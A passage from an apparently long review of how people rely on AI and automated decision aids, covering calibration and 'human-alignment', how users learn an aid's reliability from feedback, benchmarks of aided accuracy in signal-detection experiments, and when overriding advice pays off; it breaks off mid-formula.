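Perfect calibration does not guarantee that users can make good use of an aid's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this for yes-or-no decisions in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. An aid's accuracy can match its stated confidence on average at each confidence level, yet differ greatly from it among cases where the user has a particular impression of the case.

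Suppose an aid gives half of all patients a 60% chance of a tumour and the other half 40%, and both figures are correct on average. The user is worried about half the patients in each group. In the 60% group there is a patch on the scan, and the user worries about the most striking patches, which are mostly old scars. In the 40% group there is no clear patch, and the user worries because of the patient's symptoms. The true chances of a tumour are:

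| | User worried | User not worried | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid gives 60%** | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| **Aid gives 40%** | 80% | 0% | 40% |

The user's worry is also a valid sign overall, since 55% of the patients they worry about have a tumour, compared with 45% of the others. A reasonable user becomes more willing to report a tumour as either party's suspicion rises. The best rule of this kind is to report a tumour unless both parties have low suspicion, which is right 75% of the time. Few users would discover the rule with the fewest errors, which is right 85% of the time but clears exactly those patients about whom both parties are most suspicious.

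Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that there are infinitely many situations like this, and that they can arise even if the aid's stated confidence is the true probability given everything the aid can observe. Their remedy is "human-alignment", which requires that the chance of a signal never falls when the aid's confidence, the user's confidence, or both increase. If an aid has this property, some reasonable rule is also the best possible one.

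One way to achieve it is to calibrate the aid separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the user would first record whether they were worried, and the aid would then show 30%, 90%, 80% or 0%. These figures already include the user's opinion, so a user who then adjusted them for their own worry would count it twice. That leaves the user little to do except follow the number.

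Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people on four tasks to see whether the problem occurs in practice. As the theory assumes, people raised their estimates when the aid's confidence was higher, regardless of their initial estimate. On every task, they distinguished the two kinds of case better with the aid than alone. They did better than the aid only at recognising cities, where alignment was best.

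Four tasks are too few to establish the connection, and one of them fits it poorly. Alignment was worst for predicting people's incomes, yet aided users almost equalled the aid at that task. They fell well short of the aid at dating paintings, where alignment was better. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile. They then saw an aid's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The aid was perfectly calibrated in three of the groups, and the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the poorly aligned group,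 the visible cards tended to include too few red cards when the pile was redder than the aid's probability implied, and too many when it was less red.

When players' first guess was not the pile's more common colour, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it more often, by at least 15 percentage points. The theorem cannot explain much of this difference, because the best results a reasonable player could achieve were nearly the same in all groups. Another explanation is the ordinary benefit of sharing fewer errors: the player and the aid disagreed in more situations in the better-aligned groups, so the aid had more chances to correct a mistake.

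A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated its aid to players' confidence using data from 302 other people. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players finally chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often, and the evidence of any gain was weak for those who had started with the wrong colour. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from finer recalibration, which would need more data on how confident users are before they see the aid's answer.

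## How people estimate an aid's reliability

To decide when to override an aid, a user has to know how often it is right. The maker may state a figure, but it comes from test cases that may be easier than the user's own. The user can also watch the aid at work and count how often it is right. An ideal learner would use both the maker's figure and their own count.

### Combining a stated accuracy with a track record

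The standard method treats the stated accuracy as a record of earlier cases. Suppose a user reads that an aid is right 95% of the time and gives this claim the weight of 20 cases, 19 right and 1 wrong. The aid then gets 17 of the user's first 20 cases right. The combined record is 36 right out of 40, so the estimate falls from 95% to 90%.

A user who trusts the claim more might count it as 200 cases, 190 of them right. The same experience would then lower the estimate only to 94%. The claim deserves more weight the more closely the maker's test resembles the user's work and the larger that test is.

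Users can learn little about an aid's reliability from 20 cases. An aid that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting exactly 17 out of 20 right, and an aid that is right 80% of the time has a 21% chance. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a score of 17 out of 20 hardly helps a user who is right 80% of the time to decide whether the aid is more accurate than they are.

Rare failures take even longer to show up. An aid that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 50 cases, and its user could easily conclude that it never fails. For an aid that is right 95% of the time, the chance is 8%.

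### Scoring the aid by agreement

To count an aid's right answers, the user has to find out what the right answers were. A user who never does may instead count the aid as right whenever it agrees with them. In the running example, the 90% aid and the 80% user agree in 740 of 1,000 cases, so this user would rate the aid at 74% and think it worse than themselves. If errors are independent, no aid can score higher by this method than the user's own accuracy, so even a perfect aid would score only 80%.

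A user who knows their own accuracy, h, can correct the score in a yes-or-no task:

aid's accuracy = (agreement rate − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90%. An overconfident user who puts their own accuracy at 95% would instead estimate the aid's at 77%. Shared errors raise the estimate. If the user's and the aid's errors are correlated at φ = 0.3, the two agree in 81% of cases, and the correction gives an impossible 102%.

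Another approach is to score the aid only on cases where the user feels sure. The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes experiments in which people adjusted how much they relied on an AI without feedback on its accuracy, and suggests that they can do this by judging it on such cases. User A from the earlier table, who is right 95% of the time when sure, would agree with the 90% aid in 86% of those cases, which is much closer to the aid's true accuracy than 74%.

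But the cases where people feel sure are often the easy ones. In the earlier example of clear and murky scans, a user who scored the aid only on the clear scans would rate it at 94%, which is far too high for the murky ones, where the user most needs help. The aid makes 100 errors in 1,000 scans, and only 5 of them are on clear scans. Without feedback, a user notices mainly the obvious errors, which may be a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

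If people judge an aid by how often it agrees with them, more accurate users should rate the same good aid higher. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, a user who is right 70% of the time agrees in 66% of cases, and one who is right 90% of the time agrees in 82%. Two studies of face recognition give mixed evidence. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people's estimates of the system's accuracy correlated at about 0.35 with their own unaided accuracy. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), the correlation was only 0.09.

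The 2024 study also suggests that few people could apply the correction. Participants' estimates of their own unaided accuracy correlated at only 0.18 with their actual accuracy. Still, those who rated the system further above themselves tended to gain more from using it (correlation 0.27).

### When users see only some of the outcomes

Many users learn the outcome only if they act. A doctor who orders a biopsy finds out whether the patient has a tumour, but one who sends the patient home may never know. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) showed that a user in this situation may never learn whether the aid's judgement is better than their own.

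In this model, the user does not know whether the aid is better or worse than they are. For each case, the user combines their own opinion with the aid's, weighted by their current belief about the aid, and acts if a signal is likely enough to make acting worthwhile. They see the outcome only when they act, and they then use Bayes' rule to update their belief about the aid. Otherwise, their belief stays the same.

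Suppose the user has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The aid's rates are either 90% and 10% or 70% and 30%, but the user does not know which. One patient in five has a tumour, and a miss is four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Whenever the two disagree, the user should follow the aid if they think it is probably the more accurate kind and override it if they think it is probably the less accurate kind.

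Now suppose that it is the better kind. Among 100 patients, it gives these reports:

| | Aid reports a tumour | Aid reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **20 patients with a tumour** | 18 | 2 |
| **80 patients without** | 8 | 72 |

A user who follows the aid orders 26 biopsies. Each tumour found multiplies the odds that the aid is the better kind by 90/70, or about 1.3. Each needless biopsy divides them by 3, because the worse kind raises false alarms three times as often. After 18 tumours and 8 needless biopsies, the odds are about a seventieth of what they were. The user ignores the strongest evidence for the aid, the 72 healthy patients it correctly cleared, because nobody biopsied them.

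The user therefore comes to think the aid is the worse kind and starts to override it. They now order a biopsy whenever they suspect a tumour themselves, so they also see outcomes for some patients the aid has cleared. They test 32 of every 100 patients, and the aid is right about 29 of those 32, so their opinion of it recovers. They go back to following it, and the cycle starts again.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a user with a better machine will waver like this forever if the base rate is at or below a threshold, which is 33% in this example. Above that threshold, the user eventually becomes convinced that the machine is better.

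A user may fail to notice that a machine is worse than they are when the base rate is high. Most alarms are then right, whoever raises them, and a user who follows the machine never sees the signals it misses. Above a base rate of 65% in this example, such a user may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is better, or may discover the truth, depending on their luck with the early cases. Between 33% and 65%, the user eventually learns whether the machine is better or worse than they are, provided the consequences of errors still make it right to side with the better judge.

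Seeing every outcome solves the problem, and so does drawing the right conclusions from cases without an outcome. The better aid would flag about 26 patients in 100 and the worse one about 38, so a low number of alarms is evidence that the aid is the better one. In the example, the user needs to give these unverified cases only about a third of their proper weight to stop wavering.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider users who give too much weight to the aid's errors. If the user in the example gives each error a weight above about 2.1, they will eventually reject the better aid permanently. Overweighting errors also protects against a bad aid. At a base rate of 80%, the user needs a weight of about 2.1 to rule out any chance of settling on the worse one.

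These results apply after an unlimited number of cases and assume that an aid has only two possible levels of accuracy. They come from proofs, so they do not show how many real users behave this way. But they offer an explanation for why people keep overriding an aid even when they do not dislike machines. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) contrasts this explanation with "algorithm aversion", the inherent mistrust usually blamed for overriding. The German screening programme created the same conditions, because radiologists learned results promptly only for the alerts they accepted.

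### How estimates follow experience

People also depart from the ideal when they see every outcome. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, in which 240 students sorted ships on a map into six types. For each ship, the students gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw an aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct type. Finally, they estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be right.

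The aid's accuracy changed without warning in all but one condition:

| Experiment | What students were told | Aid's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 90% or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | nothing | 95% and 55% in turn, switching every 40 ships, or 75% throughout |
| 3 | 90% in the past | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

On average, the estimates moved towards the aid's true accuracy but lagged behind it and never quite reached it. They also depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong. Relying on the last result was a mistake in this task because the researchers had fixed the number of right answers in each block of eight or ten ships, so an error made the aid slightly more likely to be right about the next ship.

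Strickland and colleagues compared seven models of how people might learn from these outcomes, plus one in which they learned nothing. The most successful uses two running averages, each of which changes after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The person keeps two averages, a slow one with a small α and a fast one with a large α. The person reports the slow average, but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart, which suggests that the aid has changed.

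In one condition, the typical student had learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and switched to the fast average when the gap exceeded 31 percentage points. The next table applies those values to someone who estimates the aid's reliability at 90%. For comparison, the last column shows an ideal learner who has seen the aid get 36 out of 40 right and assumes that its accuracy never changes.

| | Slow average | Fast average | Reported estimate | Ideal learner |
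|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Aid is wrong | 87% | 59% | 87% | 88% |
| Aid is wrong again | 85% | 38% | 38% | 86% |
| Aid is right | 85% | 60% | 85% | 86% |

The slow average stays close to the ideal learner's estimate, but two errors in a row make the reported estimate drop sharply. An aid that is right 90% of the time will make two errors in a row about once in every 110 cases, so a user who reacted like this would regularly override a good aid for no reason.

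This model did best in seven of the eight conditions, but individuals varied a lot. Among the 83% of students whose answers clearly favoured one model, it best described between 17% and 48%, depending on the condition. The ideal learner in the last column best described 9% at most. When the aid's accuracy fell only from 90% to 70% and then recovered, 47% of these students showed no sign of learning. Some of them may not have been trying. The slider also returned to 50% before every estimate, which may have pulled answers towards the middle.

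An aid's accuracy can change, so giving more weight to recent outcomes is often sensible. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, report that a period of poor reliability continued to lower people's estimates after the aid had recovered. This is also partly defensible, because an aid that has failed once without warning may do so again.

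Hutchinson and colleagues found that students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they thought it more reliable than their own answer, as the confidence rule recommends. But after a period of low accuracy, acceptance and estimated reliability diverged. People's estimates of an aid's reliability therefore do not always predict whether they will follow it.

### Which errors count most

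According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. One proposed reason is that they expect machines to be perfect, so they give each error too much weight. In the model of selective feedback, this can make a user permanently give up a better aid.

Strickland and colleagues note that people's trust in an aid also depends on how difficult the cases are on which they see it fail. An error on a case that looks easy to the user suggests that a human colleague is incompetent, but it is weaker evidence against an AI system, for which different cases may be difficult. The user should ask how often such errors occur across all cases, including those where the user could not have spotted them.

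The order of the errors may also matter. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses as participants, tracked trust in an AI's advice over 21 invented cases. Trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over the other. The results suggest that changes in trust depend on which cases people see, how convincing the advice looks and where the errors fall in the sequence. The study measured trust ratings, which are not the same as estimates of accuracy.

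The participants also trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones before they learned the outcome. They were presumably comparing the advice with their own view of the case, so their own judgement would have limited how well their trust matched the AI's accuracy.

People can also fail to learn from outcomes they do see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) concludes that physicians, like the participants in earlier research, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In the study, physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had classified 30 of their 60 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. A user who struggles to learn from contradicting evidence would overrate the aid, whereas one who gives its errors too much weight would underrate it.

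The two findings can both be true. In the ship task, the screen states that the aid was wrong, so the error is obvious. If the AI expects a patient to improve and the patient does not, the prediction may still have been reasonable. Only a comparison of many patients can show that the classification is poor.

### Being told and finding out

Users have less to learn about an aid's reliability when they are told its accuracy. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of underwater mine detection, cites earlier research in which operators who were told nothing about a system's reliability formed unrealistic expectations of it. Operators who knew the system's reliability trusted and used it more appropriately.

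People seem to treat an aid's stated accuracy as one piece of evidence, which is reasonable if they doubt that it applies to their own cases. Strickland and colleagues used a model to estimate what students believed before they saw the aid's first answer. Those who had read that the aid had been right 90% of the time expected it to be right about 80% of the time, on average, compared with about 69% for those who had read nothing. This comparison is rough because the groups came from separate experiments and the starting values are model estimates.

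A general warning that an aid can make errors seems to affect people's estimates of its reliability less than a stated figure does. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that 93% of participants who had read that the AI could make errors noticed some, compared with 82% of those who had not. Among those who noticed errors, the warned participants put the error rate at 24% and the others put it at 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warning apparently made people more alert to errors but did not much change their estimates of how common errors were.

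In experiments with gambles, people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the probabilities and too little when they learn them by trial and error, a pattern called the "description-experience gap". The underweighting occurs partly because small samples often contain no rare outcomes, like the 50 faultless cases from the 98% aid. If the gap carries over to aids, a user who reads that an aid is "wrong 2% of the time" may override it too often, while one who has only seen it succeed may never override it.

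It is unclear how far the description-experience gap carries over to aids. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, using phishing warnings whose reliability people either read about or learned through use. They noted that most earlier research on automation had relied on experience alone. Eight years later, Strickland and colleagues still wrote only that description and experience may differ for aids, and cited evidence from other kinds of probability.

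Aids also differ from most gambles because users commonly get both kinds of information. What people read at the start can still matter after they have had plenty of experience with the aid, as it did in the drone experiment by Du and colleagues.

### When the aid changes

An update can make everything a user has learned about an aid out of date. Suppose a user who is right 80% of the time has seen an aid get 180 of 200 cases right, and an update then lowers the aid's accuracy to 70%. If the user keeps adding new cases to the old record, the estimated accuracy will take another 200 cases to fall from 90% to 80%. A user who follows the aid for those 200 cases will get about 140 right, compared with about 160 alone.

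A running average adapts faster. With the slow learning rate of 0.03, the estimate would reach 80% after about 23 cases. But it never settles. If the aid's accuracy stayed at 90%, the estimate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points at the slow rate and about 14 at the fast rate of 0.35, however long the user had worked with the aid.

Users who know about an update can avoid this trade-off by keeping the old record but giving it less weight, for example by counting the 200 cases as 20, with 18 right and 2 wrong. Their estimate would then fall to 80% after about 20 new cases and become steadily more precise after that. An announcement that the aid has changed is therefore useful even if the maker cannot say whether it has become better or worse.

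Small, unannounced declines in an aid's reliability are hard to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people worked with aids that started at 75% or 90% accuracy and then lost 0%, 5% or 10% of reliability without warning. People reported a failure more often when the loss was larger and when they had watched for longer, up to 100 trials. But they were less likely to report small losses in the aid that had started at 90%. After 80 or more trials, the loss in that aid also had to be larger for half of the people to report it.

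An ideal observer who knew the starting accuracy would show the reverse pattern. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the expected number of errors in 100 cases rises from 10 to 15, about 1.7 standard deviations. If it falls from 75% to 70%, the expected number rises from 25 to 30, about 1.2 standard deviations, so the better aid's decline should be easier to detect. People may have reacted to the number of errors rather than the change in it. Even after its decline, the better aid would make far fewer errors than the other did at the start.

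A user who has learned to override an aid on most cases, and who sees outcomes only when they act, may get little evidence that a new version is more reliable. The user could test the new version on old cases with known answers before relying on it. Fifty such cases would usually be enough to detect a change in accuracy from 70% to 90%, but not one from 95% to 98%.

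## How close aided users come to the best possible accuracy

To measure how well people use an aid, researchers first test them without it. They then calculate how accurate those people would be with the aid if they followed a particular strategy, and compare this benchmark with their actual accuracy when aided. Bartlett and McCarley used seven strategies as benchmarks. The next table shows how each would perform for the user (d' of 2) and aid (d' of 3) in the earlier worked example, where half of the cases contain a signal and errors are independent.

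| Strategy | What the user does | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | weights both parties' graded evidence by their d' | 3.61 | 96.4% |
| Equal weighting | gives both parties' graded evidence the same weight | 3.54 | 96.1% |
| Best criterion shift | moves the criterion by the ideal amount after each verdict | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| Either one | reports a signal if either party does | 3.09 | 88.7% |
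| Best judge decides | always sides with the more accurate party | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| Probability matching | follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, because it is right 93% of the time | 2.91 | 92.7% |
| Coin flip | follows the aid in half of disagreements | 2.42 | 88.7% |

Reporting a signal whenever either the user or the aid does gives a fairly high d' but low accuracy, because it raises the false-alarm rate to 21%. In the probability matching described earlier, the user follows the aid in disagreements as often as the aid is right in them (72% for this pair), which gives an accuracy of 90.8%. This variant and the last two strategies in the table do worse than copying the aid every time.

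### Sorting coloured dots

Bartlett and McCarley recruited 113 people at Flinders University in Australia, with an average age of about 22, for three experiments. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Before the image appeared, an aid with a d' of 3 gave its answer. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. They practised on 50 images alone and 50 with the aid, then judged 100 images each way. After every image, they learned whether they had been right.

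In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, for example "Orange 2.14". In the third, participants gained or lost five points for each answer.

| | Verdict and strength | Verdict only | Verdict, strength and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in d' from the aid | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Shortfall from best criterion shift | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Shortfall from best judge decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

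In all three experiments, people were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. Copying the aid without looking at the images would have made them right 93% of the time. In Bartlett and McCarley's pooled data, people's d' was 0.29 below that of the better judge and 0.27 above the coin-flip benchmark. The d' predicted by probability matching was the closest, at 0.11 above people's.

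People gained no more from the aid when it showed the strength of its evidence as a number than when it gave only a verdict. They could have used a simple rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and trusting their own answer when it was low. For the user in the table, the best cutoff is about 0.56. With that cutoff, this user would ignore the aid in 15% of cases and be right 95.6% of the time, more often than is possible with the verdict alone. Participants knew that higher numbers meant the aid was more likely to be right, but nobody told them how much more likely.

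People used an aid's cues no better when Bartlett and McCarley changed the cues' format in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*. In a face-matching experiment with a real recognition system, people were equally accurate whether they saw its similarity score or only its verdict. Yet participants in Li and Steyvers's falling-dots experiment made good use of an aid's confidence. They answered before they saw the aid's answer, and their benchmark was more lenient, but it is unclear whether either difference explains the better result.

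### Better aids, larger losses

In the contingent criterion model, users lose more accuracy by ignoring a better aid. A user with a d' of 2 loses about half a percentage point by ignoring an aid that is right 60% of the time, and more than 12 points by ignoring one that is right 96% of the time. In an experiment with aids of 60%, 85% and 96% accuracy, people used the worst aid almost as well as possible, although it did not improve their performance. The most accurate aid did help them, but they still fell far short of the best accuracy possible with it.

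*Leaving money on the table* varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Its 127 participants fell short of the best strategy in every condition, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A harder task lowers the user's d', so the best criterion shift is larger. People apparently don't increase their reliance enough when the aid gets better or the task gets harder.

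*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that aids made people more efficient in difficult tasks, at least when each block of trials used one kind of aid. This is compatible with the result above, because the study compared people's aided and unaided performance. An aid can help people more in a hard task even if they also leave more of its potential benefit unused.

Even an ideal user has less to add to a better aid, so a shrinking gain over the aid does not prove that people are using it worse. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search X-rays of subway passengers' bags for weapons. When the aid gave a plain "Danger" or "Safe" message, the students' d' was 70% higher than the aid's if the aid was right 70% of the time, but only 11% higher if it was right 90% of the time. Zhou had only six people at each level of reliability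 and excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which is one of the outcomes such an experiment should measure.

In Zhou's experiment, graded messages, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for uncertain cases, did harm when people used the best aid. People's d' with this 90% aid was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. The experiment had few participants, so this is weak evidence that graded messages are harmful, but it doesn't support the idea that they help.

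### Luggage and faces

Random dots are unlike anything people judge at work, so researchers have repeated the comparison with more realistic images. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), participants searched coloured X-rays of luggage for a knife, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Relative to the benchmarks, they did worse than people had with the dots, and their accuracy was closest to the coin-flip strategy's. Results were similar across three experiments that varied when the aid's verdict appeared, how certain people were about what to look for, and how common knives were.

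Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In two of their experiments, 101 people had help from a simulated recognition system that was right on 82 of 84 pairs. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 85%, a large improvement of 1.1 standard deviations. But they still got only about 71 of the 84 pairs right, about 11 fewer than if they had always copied the system's answer.

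In all five of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people using the system were less accurate on average than the system alone. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and found that people's performance was again closest to that of the least efficient strategies. However, in a later experiment with a system that was right 95% of the time, a few people who used it made no mistakes.

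### Why people fall short

Much of the shortfall comes from users shifting their criterion too little in response to the aid's verdict. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to their data, the average criterion was −0.54 after one verdict and +0.60 after the other, about half as far from zero as the best positions, −1.19 and +1.19. But a user of average skill with those criteria would be right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than participants were, so participants may have lost some accuracy in another way.

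Aided users may sometimes have copied the aid without weighing their own evidence. A model in which each person did this on a fixed share of trials fitted the data as well as the sluggish criterion did, but only if that share varied evenly across people from none of the trials to all of them. Bartlett and McCarley thought people were unlikely to have so little in common, and preferred the sluggish criterion. The later experiments in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* favoured a mixture of the two.

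Probability matching predicts participants' overall d' well, but they probably weren't doing it. Someone who followed the aid in 93% of disagreements would show an apparent criterion shift of about 2 after each verdict, and someone who followed it in 72% would show one of about 1.2. The participants' shift was only about 0.6. Designers can still use probability matching to roughly forecast how accurate aided users will be, at least in tasks like this one.

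Overconfidence alone is also an unlikely explanation. To justify moving the criterion only half as far, participants would have had to believe they were right about 98% of the time without the aid. They were right about 84% of the time, and they received feedback after every answer.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people ignored the strength of the aid's evidence to save effort, because using it meant reading and remembering a number before each image. That is plausible, but saving effort cannot explain why they overrode the aid so often, since copying every verdict would have been easier and more accurate. The points in the third experiment made no clear difference, though a larger reward might have.

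People may also want to stay involved in the decision. Copying an aid 100 times is dull, and participants may have felt that the experimenters expected them to contribute. The estate agents kept most valuations for themselves although they expected the AI to do better, which is consistent with this explanation. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) also reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people did with an aid. If the only difficulty were weighing two opinions, human pairs should struggle too. But two people can also discuss a case, so the comparison does not show that the wish to stay involved explains the difference.

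### Detecting conflicts between aircraft

People came closer to the best possible accuracy in a simulated air-traffic task, where they were about as accurate as the aid. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people judge whether two aircraft would pass too close. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half with an aid that was right 90% of the time.

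| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without the aid | 89% |
| When the aid was right | 94% |
| When the aid was wrong | 73% |
| With the aid, overall | 92% |

The user and the aid together did better than either did alone, but the best criterion shift would have raised their accuracy to about 95%. This fits the contingent criterion model, in which weighting errors do the least harm when the user and the aid are equally good.

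However, the same people followed the aid too often to maximize their bonus. In the aided trials, they earned one point for a right decision, lost nine for wrongly following the aid, and lost one for any other error. At the accuracies in the table, participants earned about 62 points per 100 decisions, but they would have earned about 69 by ignoring the aid. They knew that following wrong advice carried a substantially larger penalty than rejecting right advice, but they did not know the exact penalties. Whether people rely on an aid too little or too much can depend on how the researcher weights errors.

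Strickland and colleagues also used response times to work out how the advice affected each decision. In their model, evidence for "conflict" and for "no conflict" builds up separately, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer. Advice mostly slowed the buildup of evidence for the answer it did not recommend, rather than speeding up the buildup for the one it did. People who correctly rejected wrong advice took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for similar cases without the aid. Correct advice did not make people faster.

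Advice that only slows down the opposing answer cannot produce a decision by itself, so the user still has to look at the aircraft. This protects against blind copying, which the bonus scheme was designed to discourage, but it also limits how much a very good aid can help. With the more reliable aid in *Automated decision aids*, however, people treated the advice itself as evidence.

### From students to professionals

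Most of these participants were students or volunteers with little at stake, and many had used the aid for less than an hour. Professionals have more practice and skill, but they do not always gain more from an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners had a d' of 2.31, compared with 1.32 for novices. An aid improved the novices' detection by 1.1 standard deviations but did not significantly improve the screeners'. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed statistical significance. Even a real difference would not show that the screeners used the aid badly, because a more skilled user has less to gain from the same aid.

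An experiment with 122 airport screeners gives clearer evidence of a serious mistake. When an explosives detector raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, so that only 30% of its alarms were correct, the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms.

Real aids can also mislead people in ways that a one-word verdict cannot. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 99 professional screeners with a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around suspicious areas. Sometimes the frame marked a harmless part of a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere, and screeners missed more knives when this happened. The benchmarks assume that an aid leaves the user's own evidence unchanged, but a misplaced frame can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen.

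Huegli and colleagues report that modern detectors of this kind catch 75% to 90% of explosives, with false-alarm rates of 6% to 20%. Even the best of these rates give a d' of 2.8, slightly below that of the aid in the dot experiments. If efficiency falls as aids improve, screeners may use their detectors more efficiently than the students used their aid.

Researchers generated the laboratory aids' errors at random, so the aids erred independently of their users. Real aids share some of their users' errors, so benchmarks that assume independence would make users seem less efficient than they are. But shared errors don't affect the simplest comparison, which is between the aided user and the aid alone.

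That comparison matters most where AI is far more accurate than its users. In Microsoft's simulated emergency cases, physicians who settled every disagreement with the AI by coin flip would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone. The laboratory results don't establish that physicians would settle disagreements this way, and a chatbot's fluent explanation may persuade people more than the word "Orange". Still, the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave an AI's predictions only about a quarter of the ideal weight, so trained professionals can also rely too little on an aid.

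## Whether people can tell the aid's good advice from its bad advice

Overriding an aid raises accuracy only if the overrides fall mostly on its wrong recommendations. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, illustrated this with an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user considers each recommendation, accepts half at random, and works out their own answers to the rest. Considering the advice has used up some of their time, so only 40% of these answers are right. The user's overall accuracy is therefore 55%, the average of 70% and 40%, which is lower than the 60% they would have reached by ignoring the aid.

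A moderately discerning user accepts 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. In 100 cases, this user accepts 49 right recommendations and rejects 42 recommendations, half of them right. At 40% accuracy, the user gets about 17 of those 42 cases right, for an overall accuracy of 66%. This is better than working alone but worse than accepting everything.

The result depends heavily on the 40%, which is assumed, not measured. If rejecting advice did not reduce the user's accuracy, the discerning user would be right 74% of the time and would beat the aid. The break-even point is 50%.

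Lehner and colleagues also assume that a user who rejects advice is equally likely to answer correctly whether the advice was good or bad. This assumption can't hold in a yes-or-no task, where rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer and rejecting right advice never does. In such a task, the discerning user would be right 70% of the time, the same as if they always accepted the advice, and the random user would be right 50% of the time.

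Shared errors lower the discerning user's accuracy. If the aid is right in every case the user would get right, that accuracy is 67%. The fair comparison is with 74%, because the 67% assumes that the user has lost no accuracy through lack of time. Lehner and colleagues call the effect small because they compare the 67% with the earlier 66% example, which they misstate as 68%.

A user who can tell good advice from bad can also benefit from a poor aid. If the aid is right only 55% of the time, but the user accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, the user reaches 68% accuracy even with the time penalty.

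### The break-even condition

Signal detection theory can describe how well people judge advice, just as it describes how well they find tumours. The signal is a correct recommendation, so following correct advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. A high d' means that the user can tell good advice from bad well, and the criterion reflects how ready the user is to follow advice in general. The hit and false-alarm rates cover only cases where the user's own judgement differs from the aid's, because following the advice changes nothing when they agree.

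In a yes-or-no task, overriding beats always following only if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. If errors are independent, this means that

h(1 − a)(1 − false-alarm rate) > a(1 − h)(1 − hit rate)

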